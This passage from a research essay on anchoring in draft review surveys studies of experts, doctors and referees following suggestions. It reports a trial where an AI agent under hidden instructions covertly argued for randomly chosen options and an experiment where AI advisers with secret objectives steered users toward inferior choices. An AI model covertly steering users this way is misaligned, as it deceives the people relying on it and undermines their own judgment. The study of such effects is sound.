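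Court records are consistent with prosecutors' demands influencing judges. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed the prosecution's requests, and a 2003 study by Dhami in which bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions. German data published by Schünemann in 1988 link sentences to the requests of both sides. The closest parallel to a draft is a probation officer's recommendation, and Ebbesen and Konečni found in 1981 that sentences in a California felony court depended heavily on it. Like a clerk's draft, the recommendation came from an official who was not a party to the case, and it was the first information the judge received.

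None of these records can show how much the demand changed the sentence. Suppose a prosecutor asks for 9 months for a shoplifter and 48 for an armed robber, and a judge who never hears either demand gives 6 months and 36. Across many such cases, demands and sentences would be almost perfectly correlated even though the demands had no influence, because the prosecutor and the judge are responding to the same crimes. A prosecutor who knows the judge may also ask for what that judge usually gives, so the judge influences the demand.

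Researchers can compare cases with the same offence and criminal record. This removes part of the problem, but the file may omit things that both the prosecutor and the judge noticed, such as a frightened witness or a defendant who showed no remorse. An agency's own figures on how often referees sign drafts unchanged would have the same problem.

A better test in court would compare defendants whose prosecutors were assigned by rota. Some prosecutors ask for longer sentences than others in similar cases, and under a rota only chance would determine which defendants drew a harsh one. If those defendants received longer sentences, the prosecutors would be the cause. The comparison could not isolate the effect of the demand itself, however, because a harsh prosecutor might also argue the case more forcefully. An agency can test the effect of drafts more easily because it controls them. It can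 withhold them from a random share of files and compare the rulings, which no court could do with a prosecutor's demand.

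## Experts reviewing answers suggested by AI

An agency can learn whether drafts change rulings by withholding them from a random share of files. It can learn more by varying the drafts' recommendations, because reviewers who decide for themselves should reach much the same decisions whatever the draft recommends. Researchers have begun to run experiments like this with AI. In some, the AI argued for a randomly chosen option, and in others the researchers planted mistakes in its answers.

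### An agent that took sides by coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI, the AI does the legwork while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Nevada makes a similar assumption about its referees. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption about AI in a randomised trial for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

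The researchers recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each analyst received data from a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and thought extending it was worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts spent roughly an hour on the task with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code and discusses the work with its user.

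Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time on farms that joined and farms that didn't | Direct comparison of the two groups, adjusted for their differences |
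| Farms covered | Farms that joined | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of the first four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

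A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know about the coin flip. According to KIberblick's German account of the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

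The researchers couldn't count mistakes because there were no right answers. They also couldn't learn much from agreement alone, since an analyst who agreed with the agent might have made the same choice without it. Random assignment solves both problems. Suppose 70 percent of analysts would choose yield per hectare on their own and the agent has no influence. About 70 percent will then choose it both in the group whose agent favours it and in the group whose agent favours the alternative. The first group agrees with its agent 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, for an average of 50 percent. That average would be the same whatever the analysts preferred, so agreement far above 50 percent must come from the agent's influence.

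Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. If that rate was the same whichever option the agent favoured, 86 percent chose a given option when the agent favoured it and 14 percent when it favoured the other. This matches the difference of 72 percentage points that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

This is a much stronger influence than most experiments with bare numbers have found. An effect of 72 points out of a possible 100 corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.72, twice the 0.36 for both the wheel of fortune and the German judges, though the comparison between choices and numerical estimates is rough. Earlier results had also suggested that anchors have little effect when people choose between two options. Doctors' treatment choices, for example, stayed the same after different anchors, but those anchors were numbers,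 whereas the analysts heard a case for one side. A referee who only has to decide whether to grant benefits may therefore be more influenced by a draft than the older experiments implied.

### The recommendation at the end

The coin flip had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110). Because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on recommendations.

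The analysts based their recommendations on an estimate, and the agent had already influenced the choices behind it. In a further analysis that they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each recommendation would be to roll out or discontinue, using only the first four coin flips. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The small sample makes the 82 percent imprecise, but it makes sense that influencing the estimate would also influence the recommendation.

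Benefits appeals work similarly. Before deciding on a claimant's penalty, a referee has to establish whether the claimant knew about the duty to report earnings, whether a phone call counts as a report, and which weeks the rule covers. If the draft already answers these questions, the referee has little left to decide. The referee could weigh the proposed penalty independently and still sign the draft ruling, because the draft's findings make that ruling almost inevitable.

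### How the analysts came to agree

On 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. The researchers point out that many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39 percent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose differently.

Some analysts took a side first. When the agent then argued for the other option, they switched 60 percent of the time, and the agent's disagreement raised the chance of a switch by 53 percentage points. By contrast, the students moved only 27 percent of the way towards advice about historical dates. However, the 50 analysts made 200 analytical decisions in total, and the agent spoke first on about 154, leaving at most 46 in which the analyst could have gone first. The agent would have disagreed on roughly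 half of those, so the 60 percent rests on a couple of dozen decisions at most. It also doesn't show what would happen if every analyst had to commit to a view beforehand.

According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 people, a modest benefit of experience would be hard to detect. Expertise also might not help here because it lets people recognise a bad option, and the agent never had to argue for one.

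Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences, and analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

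Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, and it applies to other sources too. The listing price influenced the real-estate agents' valuations as strongly as the students', but The Transmitter reports that the students admitted this while the agents mostly denied it and cited the features of the house. Still, the gap between 77 and 15 percent doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the AI's influence. Someone who accepts a good argument can repeat it as their own reason without hiding anything. The analysts were asked to defend their choices, and they could defend yield per hectare without mentioning who first suggested it.

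The agent made its case openly and the analysts could have argued back, but they couldn't see that it would have argued just as well for the other side. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subliminal manipulation, according to 凤凰网, but that term doesn't fit an argument made openly.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial doesn't separate anchoring from persuasion. The agent named an option and gave reasons for it, and either could have moved the analysts. Or many of them may have had no strong preference and agreed because it was easy. When both options are defensible, agreeing doesn't lower expected accuracy, and Collins would hardly call it a bias. Researchers could test these explanations by adding one group whose agent names its option without arguing for it, and another whose agent makes the best case for both. They could also tell some analysts about the coin flip,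 as in the experiments where people know the numbers are arbitrary.

Hidden instructions made the agent an advocate, unlike most drafting tools. But an agent run without such instructions also favored certain options, choosing the same five in 91 percent of runs. In ordinary use, analysts would therefore all get arguments for the same side. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus.

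The study used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after 17 of the 50 analysts had started, and researchers who have seen early data can choose the comparisons that look best. Late registration could hardly produce a difference of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the borderline results.

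The agent also seems to have improved the work. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts using the agent. They had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. If the agent did cause the improvement, an agency that removed such a tool to protect its reviewers' independence would bring back many clear errors.

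### Planted errors in medical diagnosis

Unlike a choice between two measures of productivity, a diagnosis can be factually wrong, so researchers can plant errors in an AI's answers and count how many the doctor misses. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each with a suggestion presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists classified an image correctly.

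| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how the radiologists would have done without one. Experience clearly helped the radiologists, unlike the judges and the analysts. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, presumably because they could see that it didn't match the image. Even so, they got more than half of these images wrong.

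An older study described in The Transmitter found that skill could even be a disadvantage. Fifty professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without a computer aid, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers with it. Six readers are too few to support a general rule. If the researchers identified them by their unaided scores, some would probably have scored lower on a second round anyway.

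The tools in these studies gave a mark or a category. A language model can also write out a line of reasoning, which makes its output more like a draft. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors' reactions to such output in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

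The doctors who received flawed suggestions had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. The average difference between the groups is smaller than the effect of a wrong suggestion on a doctor who reads it. The errors appeared in only three of the six cases, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, and about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. An average difference of 10 points across all six cases, for example, would mean a difference of 20 points in the three cases with errors, if the errors affected only those cases. If the errors also affected only the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, the difference among those doctors would be about 29 points.

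However, the same comparison can overstate the harm of having the tool, because both groups had it. If doctors scored 75 percent alone, 85 percent with a correct suggestion and 70 percent with a wrong one, the two groups would differ by 15 points on the flawed cases. Only 5 of those points would be harm from the wrong suggestions, and the other 10 would be the benefit of correct ones.

AI-Rx concludes from the trial that training doesn't prevent automation bias and that better education isn't the solution. The first claim is fair if it means that training doesn't eliminate the bias. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

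Doctors also make the opposite mistake of overruling good suggestions. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI tool performed better than two thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overruled its confident predictions. Doctors may make both mistakes because they have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, as in the experiments with good and poor advisers.

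### Counting both kinds of mistake

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) counted the wrong suggestions that people accepted and the correct ones they rejected. The 2,784 participants were crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, so the study provides little evidence about expertise. But the large sample let the researchers vary the review process.

Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure presented as an AI's answer, though the researchers had prepared all the figures. Participants judged whether the figure was correct under a set of rules printed below it. The researchers scored only the last seven of ten tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. Accuracy was 66 to 68 percent. Approving every figure would have scored 43 percent and rejecting every figure 57 percent, so the reviewers did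 better than either, but not by much.

Reviewers caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table the figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent accepted it. These failures may not involve anchoring, because people who don't understand a rule would also get the answer wrong on their own. But they suggest which errors in a draft a quick review would miss. A referee might easily notice that a draft gives the wrong date for a payslip, but would find it harder to catch a misapplied rule on part-time earnings, especially if they were new.

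Half the participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first group rejected fewer figures. Beck and colleagues stress that this group let more errors through, which they describe as a loss of engagement. But the group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' attitudes, demographics and time on the task. An agency that makes its referees write a replacement for every passage they strike out should therefore expect fewer changes, including fewer unnecessary ones. Whether accuracy falls depends on how many of the changes they no longer make were needed.

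Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably approved more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. This is not enough evidence for agencies to choose sceptical reviewers, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70 percent of errors but rejects 35 percent of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60 percent and rejects 25. On the seven scored tables, the sceptic would judge 68 percent of figures correctly and the enthusiast 66 percent. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the enthusiast would judge about 74 percent correctly and the sceptic 66 percent.

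The AI's first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this hardly changed how they judged the rest. That seems to contradict the studies of algorithm aversion, but people in those studies learned the right answers. The crowdworkers never did, so many may not have realised that the first three figures were wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference.

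### Advisers with a hidden objective

The agent in Anthropic's trial argued for options that were as good as the alternatives. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an AI adviser promotes a worse option. PNAS published the final version of the paper in September 2026.

The 233 participants were not experts. Each faced three everyday decisions, either about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three inferior ones, for example a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, and another had an adviser with secret instructions to promote a particular inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's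 *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, under these instructions, the AI would earn 100 points if the user ended up with that option, 50 for another inferior one and none for the best. A third group had an adviser with the same objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

The hidden objective made the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. The share who did so rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The tactics did not reliably increase the effect. These participants had all rated the options before the conversation, so unlike most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial, they had already formed a view. Because the options differed in quality, shifting towards the one the adviser promoted was a mistake.

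Most participants still found the advisers helpful. In the purchase decisions, 87 percent of those whose adviser had a hidden objective called it helpful, as did 79 percent of those whose adviser also used tactics and 98 percent of those with the neutral adviser. Without prompting, 13 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but nobody with the neutral adviser did. The tactics may have made participants more suspicious without making the adviser more effective. If an agency's drafting tool favoured refusals, asking referees whether they liked the drafts would probably not reveal it.

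Unlike a draft, these advisers had a profile of each participant's personality and could answer objections as they came up, in conversations of at least ten turns. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost no money for preferring the worst fitness tracker. Participants could not check the AI's claims about a product that existed only in the experiment, whereas a referee with the file open can check a draft's claims against the documents.

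## Editing a written draft compared with writing from nothing

A reviewer can keep a draft's words without accepting its judgment. Suppose a referee hears an appeal, decides on a 12-month bar and then opens a 1,000-word draft with a 20-month bar. The referee changes the number, rewrites a paragraph of reasons and signs the rest. About 90 percent of the ruling's text comes from the draft, but the draft didn't affect the referee's decision. Another referee, who would also have chosen 12 months without the draft, rewrites the text from top to bottom but keeps the 20-month bar, so the outcome comes from the draft even though little of the wording does.

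Because editing saves typing, final texts will resemble drafts whether or not anyone's judgment has moved. Researchers have three ways of telling the difference:

- They can plant errors in the draft, as in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, and count how many survive. A reviewer who spots a serious error is unlikely to keep it just to save typing, although some reviewers might have made the same mistake alone.
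- They can randomly vary what the draft recommends, as Anthropic's researchers did with their AI agent. Even then, some people may keep a recommendation only because changing it is tedious.
- They can have one group write from nothing. This shows what people decide without a draft, but the two groups' texts will differ in length and style anyway, so the comparison has to be of decisions or content.

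Records of everyday work usually involve none of these.

### Doctors' replies to patients

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 doctors at a Dutch hospital sent over 16 weeks. For each message, the doctor saw the patient's question and a draft by GPT-4, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. Doctors started from the draft 58 percent of the time, but only 43 percent of those replies kept a substantial part of it, defined as a word match of at least 10 percent. In those replies, a quarter of the total, 86 percent of the draft's words typically reappeared, compared with 16 percent when doctors started from a blank page.

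The doctors chose which drafts to use and had good reason to keep those that matched what they already planned to write, so the gap between 86 and 16 percent doesn't measure anchoring. The 16 percent isn't a baseline for unaided writing either, because those doctors had also seen the draft. In one example from the study, the draft tells a patient to wait up to three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The doctor's reply shares little of the draft's wording, but in it the doctor also mentions three weeks and advises waiting four. The doctor may have already known the three-week figure or picked it up from the draft, and counting matching words can't show which.

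The count also depends on how matching words are measured. The 302 replies that fell below the 10 percent threshold on one measure had a median match of 58 percent on another.

The drafts did not save time overall. Doctors who kept much of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank page (74 seconds compared with 88), but they took longer to begin, so both groups took about two and a half minutes in total. Editing may still have felt less tiring.

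Elsewhere, doctors and nurses have mostly ignored such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19 percent of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live trials, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. The low use may reflect the quality of the drafts as well as a tendency to give suggestions too little weight. In New York, use rose from 12 to 20 percent after the hospital system refined its instructions to the model.

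In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered messages from fictional patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

Deleting text takes work, so length alone is weak evidence of anchoring. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as explaining a condition or telling the patient to come in urgently. Across these categories, the edited replies did not differ detectably from the drafts (p = 0.81) but differed clearly from the doctors' own replies. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and were less likely to include instructions to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next.

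The extra education is easy to explain without anchoring. A busy doctor who writes 34 words has no time to explain a side effect, but will keep a good explanation that is already in the draft. An instruction to come in takes only a sentence to add, so a doctor who would have written it unaided but leaves it out when editing has probably come to see the case as less urgent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. The overall comparison is consistent with this, but it doesn't separate the added explanations from the missing instructions. The doctors also always wrote their own replies before editing drafts, so practice or fatigue could have contributed.

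In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if nobody edited it, and in one that it could cause death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. These counts include only the dangers that the doctors noticed, and a study that planted errors in the drafts would show how many they miss.

### Agreement without accuracy

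The six doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. For the clinical content of the replies, kappa averaged 0.10 when the doctors wrote alone and 0.52 when they edited drafts. People who start from the same draft can agree more without being right more often, though an agency would probably welcome such an increase, since claimants with similar cases should get similar rulings.

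Suppose two referees each decide 80 percent of appeals correctly. They err independently and wrongly grant benefits as often as they wrongly deny them. Both are right on 64 percent of appeals and both wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. If half of all claimants deserve benefits, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.36. Now suppose both referees receive the same drafts, which are also right 80 percent of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs. Each referee signs a random half of the drafts unread and decides the other appeals alone. They both sign unread on a quarter of appeals and always agree there. They agree on 68 percent of the rest. Overall agreement rises to 76 percent and kappa to 0.52, but each referee is still right on 80 percent of appeals.

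Something similar can happen when researchers build answer keys for testing computer programs. To test a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, they need sentences with correct analyses. People often produce these by correcting a parser's output, partly because a 1993 study found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better and more consistent results.

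In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) compared analyses written from nothing with corrected drafts from different sources. Five students with months of training in the task worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote a syntactic analysis from nothing, a second corrected that analysis, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students were assigned to these roles at random, and those making corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the draft.

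This gave three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows each parser's score against each key, measured as the percentage of words it linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis written by a student, then corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, then corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, then corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

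The parsers scored equally well against the students' own analyses, but each scored 3 or 4 points higher than the other on the key based on its own output. Each also scored higher on the key based on the other parser's output than on the students' key, probably because the two parsers shared some tendencies.

Berzak and colleagues then checked whether the parser-based keys were worse or just different. For each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the competing labels wherever the keys disagreed, without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the student-written key to the Turbo-based one 62 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the type of label, and to the RBG-based one 57 to 61 percent of the time. Their preference for the student-written label rose to 74 to 85 percent when a student had approved a parser's label that matched neither the other parser's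 label nor the student-written key.

Correcting a label took only a few keystrokes, so the students are unlikely to have let these mistakes through to save typing. They may have found the parser's label convincing, or they may have checked less thoroughly because a label was already there. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the key is less accurate either way.

Nevada's accuracy target, which relies on state workers' opinions of finished rulings, has the same weakness as these keys. A fairer test would be to have referees decide a sample of appeals without seeing the drafts, and then compare the outcomes.

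### Wording that survives editing

Translators often correct machine translations instead of starting from scratch. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared corrected translations with translations from scratch in three collections of news and subtitles. Among other measures, it used variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In all six comparisons, the corrected translations were less varied than those from scratch, by 1 to 5 percent. Raw machine output was less varied still, at 3 to 11 percent below the translations from scratch.

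These figures give a rough one-anchor index, with the machine's output as the anchor. For English subtitles in German, variety was 3.9 percent lower in the corrected translations and 10.9 percent lower in the raw output, so the index is 3.9/10.9, or 0.35. The other five comparisons give values from about 0.2 to 0.7. Each collection has a flaw that makes these values imprecise. For instance, volunteers may have translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the correcting. But the result has the same direction in every collection, even though their flaws differ.

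A translator who finds a good word already in place has no reason to replace it. The machine's vocabulary can therefore survive even when the translator makes every judgment independently, so its presence doesn't show that the translators misjudged what a sentence meant. Toral cites studies in which corrected machine translations had as few errors as translations written from scratch, or fewer.

In a ruling, though, the choice between two acceptable words can matter. The draft may say that the claimant "concealed" some earnings, which implies intent, when the referee would have written "did not report". The referee may miss a difference that a court hearing a further appeal might notice.

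In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political statements, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each statement. An AI model then wrote its own version from the rating, the list or the paragraph, which the participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's text only 23 percent of the time, and the edited versions were typically still about 96 percent identical to the AI's.

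Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Most participants said they would not want to seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time. In a follow-up study, warning participants that AI could distort how they came across made no clear difference to how often they edited.

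Saving effort doesn't explain this preference well, because the participants had already written a paragraph they could have used. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They could have been right, since many people struggle to put an opinion into words, but reading a fluent paragraph might also have changed what they took their opinion to be. Readers' impressions aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Asking participants to rate their agreement again after editing would test this more directly.

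In the studies of numerical advice, people who had given their own answer first tended to keep it, whereas these participants readily gave up their own paragraphs. One likely reason is that the AI's version argued for their side, so accepting it did not feel like changing their mind. A referee who has decided to refuse benefits may just as readily accept a draft that also refuses them. If the referee thinks the evidence slightly favours refusal but signs a draft saying that it "clearly shows" misconduct, the ruling will overstate the referee's confidence.

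Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that an agency could not prevent this just by having referees give the tool their notes. The AI shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across 20 qualities, such as confidence and clarity, when it had only the participant's rating, and by 10.2 points when it had the list of reasons. When it had the full paragraph, the shift fell to between 4.8 and 6.0 points, depending on whether it was told to rewrite the paragraph or improve it. A tool that edits what the referee has written would therefore distort less than one that writes from notes, but it would also save less work.

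In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues asked 297 people with a background in computer science to improve the abstracts of published papers. Participants earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited abstract. Some started from the published abstract and others from a version by GPT-4o. When they didn't know the source, they changed an average of 245 characters of the AI's text and 310 of the published text. Participants with doctorates, however, changed the AI's text more than the published text. Reviewers accepted about the same share of both, 71 and 73 percent.

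These edit counts aren't a sound measure of anchoring. Participants found the AI's abstracts more readable and made fewer changes to readable texts, so they may have left the AI's text alone because it needed less work. Nobody wrote an abstract from scratch, and the researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the light editing was a failure of judgment. The result for participants with doctorates could mean that experienced writers see faults in AI prose that others miss, but it comes from a subgroup comparison and needs to be replicated.

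Acceptance is also an odd measure of quality here. Reviewers scored each edited abstract against the published one from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good, but a score of 50 counted as a rejection. A participant who received the published abstract and rightly left it unchanged could therefore expect a rejection.

Telling participants that AI had written their draft did not make them edit it more. They changed an average of 211 characters when they knew and 245 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An agency shouldn't assume that labelling its drafts as AI-generated will make referees scrutinise them more closely.

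### Studies that found little or no effect

A tool can also summarise a file and leave the writing to the reviewer. For *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students find passages in legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and judge how good the complaints were. Students got a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the complaint, both, or neither. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Highlighting cut the time by about 30 percent with no measurable loss of quality, but it saved less time when combined with a summary.

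This is reassuring about short summaries, but one sentence leaves little room for a slant. The experiment also compared having a summary with having none, so it can't show what would happen if two summaries of the same complaint were slanted in opposite directions. A page-long summary that mentioned the unreported payslips but omitted the claimant's phone call could still influence a referee. Highlighting has the advantage of keeping the reader in the original document, although a tool that highlighted only the payslips might influence the referee in the same way.

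Two more null results come from peer review of scientific papers. Reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores, but they seldom do. At one large conference in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in under 10 percent of reviews. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers anchor on their own first scores. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Half saw the animation, which showed a large improvement. The others saw only a frozen frame, which showed a tiny one. After this second group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

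If the two groups had scored alike, a random reviewer from the animation group would have given a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group half the time, counting ties as half. For the paper's evaluation, the figure was 64 percent before the correction and 49 percent after it. For the overall score, it was 59 percent before and 50 percent after. The study found no sign that the reviewers who had started too low still scored lower after the correction.

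The study could not measure this precisely, however. If these reviewers had stayed a third of the way towards their first scores, which is roughly the effect of the wheel of fortune, the 64 percent would have fallen to about 55. With 108 participants, chance can easily move the figure by 5 points. The reviewers also knew why their first score was wrong and in which direction, and Simmons and colleagues found that people adjust further when they know the direction. The study is good evidence that reviewers can abandon a judgment when someone shows them that it rested on a mistake. A referee who learns that a draft has counted the same payslip twice is in that position, but one who merely finds a draft plausible is not. The reviewers also started from their own opinion, whereas a draft comes from someone else.

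*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two reviewing policies at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser rules. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rules. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser rules were about 7 percent longer.

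The researchers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer under each policy. The average difference between their scores was 0.002 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.07).

That estimate is precise, but it measures the effect of the policy rather than the effect of drafts, because even the looser rules forbade reviewers to let a model assess the paper, suggest points or draft the review. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 23 percent of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 37 percent of those under the looser rules admitted at least one forbidden use.

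Rule-breaking on this scale makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the policy affected scores only through the use of models, the largest possible effect of using one is the largest policy effect within the confidence interval, 0.07 points, divided by the share of reviewers whose use the policy changed. In the survey, 92 percent of reviewers under the looser rules reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban, so the effect per reviewer could be at most 0.1 points in either direction. But a program that detects AI-written text classed 48 percent of a sample of the randomly assigned reviewers' reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the looser rules. If that 13-point difference is a better estimate of the share of reviews the policy changed, the effect could be as large as half a point per review.

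Averages can also hide anchoring. Suppose a model praises half of the papers and criticises the other half, and reviewers move towards its opinion each time. Some scores rise, others fall, and the average stays the same. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the model's opinion of each paper with the change in that paper's score.

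## Whether warnings, incentives or deciding first reduce anchoring

An agency that wants the benefit of drafts without their undue influence can warn reviewers, reward accuracy, ask them to argue against the draft, make them decide before they see it, or change what the screen shows. A remedy helps only if it supplies what reviewers lack, which might be awareness of the draft's influence, effort, contrary facts or an opinion of their own. Remedies that weaken the influence of every draft also make reviewers benefit less from good ones.

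### Telling people about the effect

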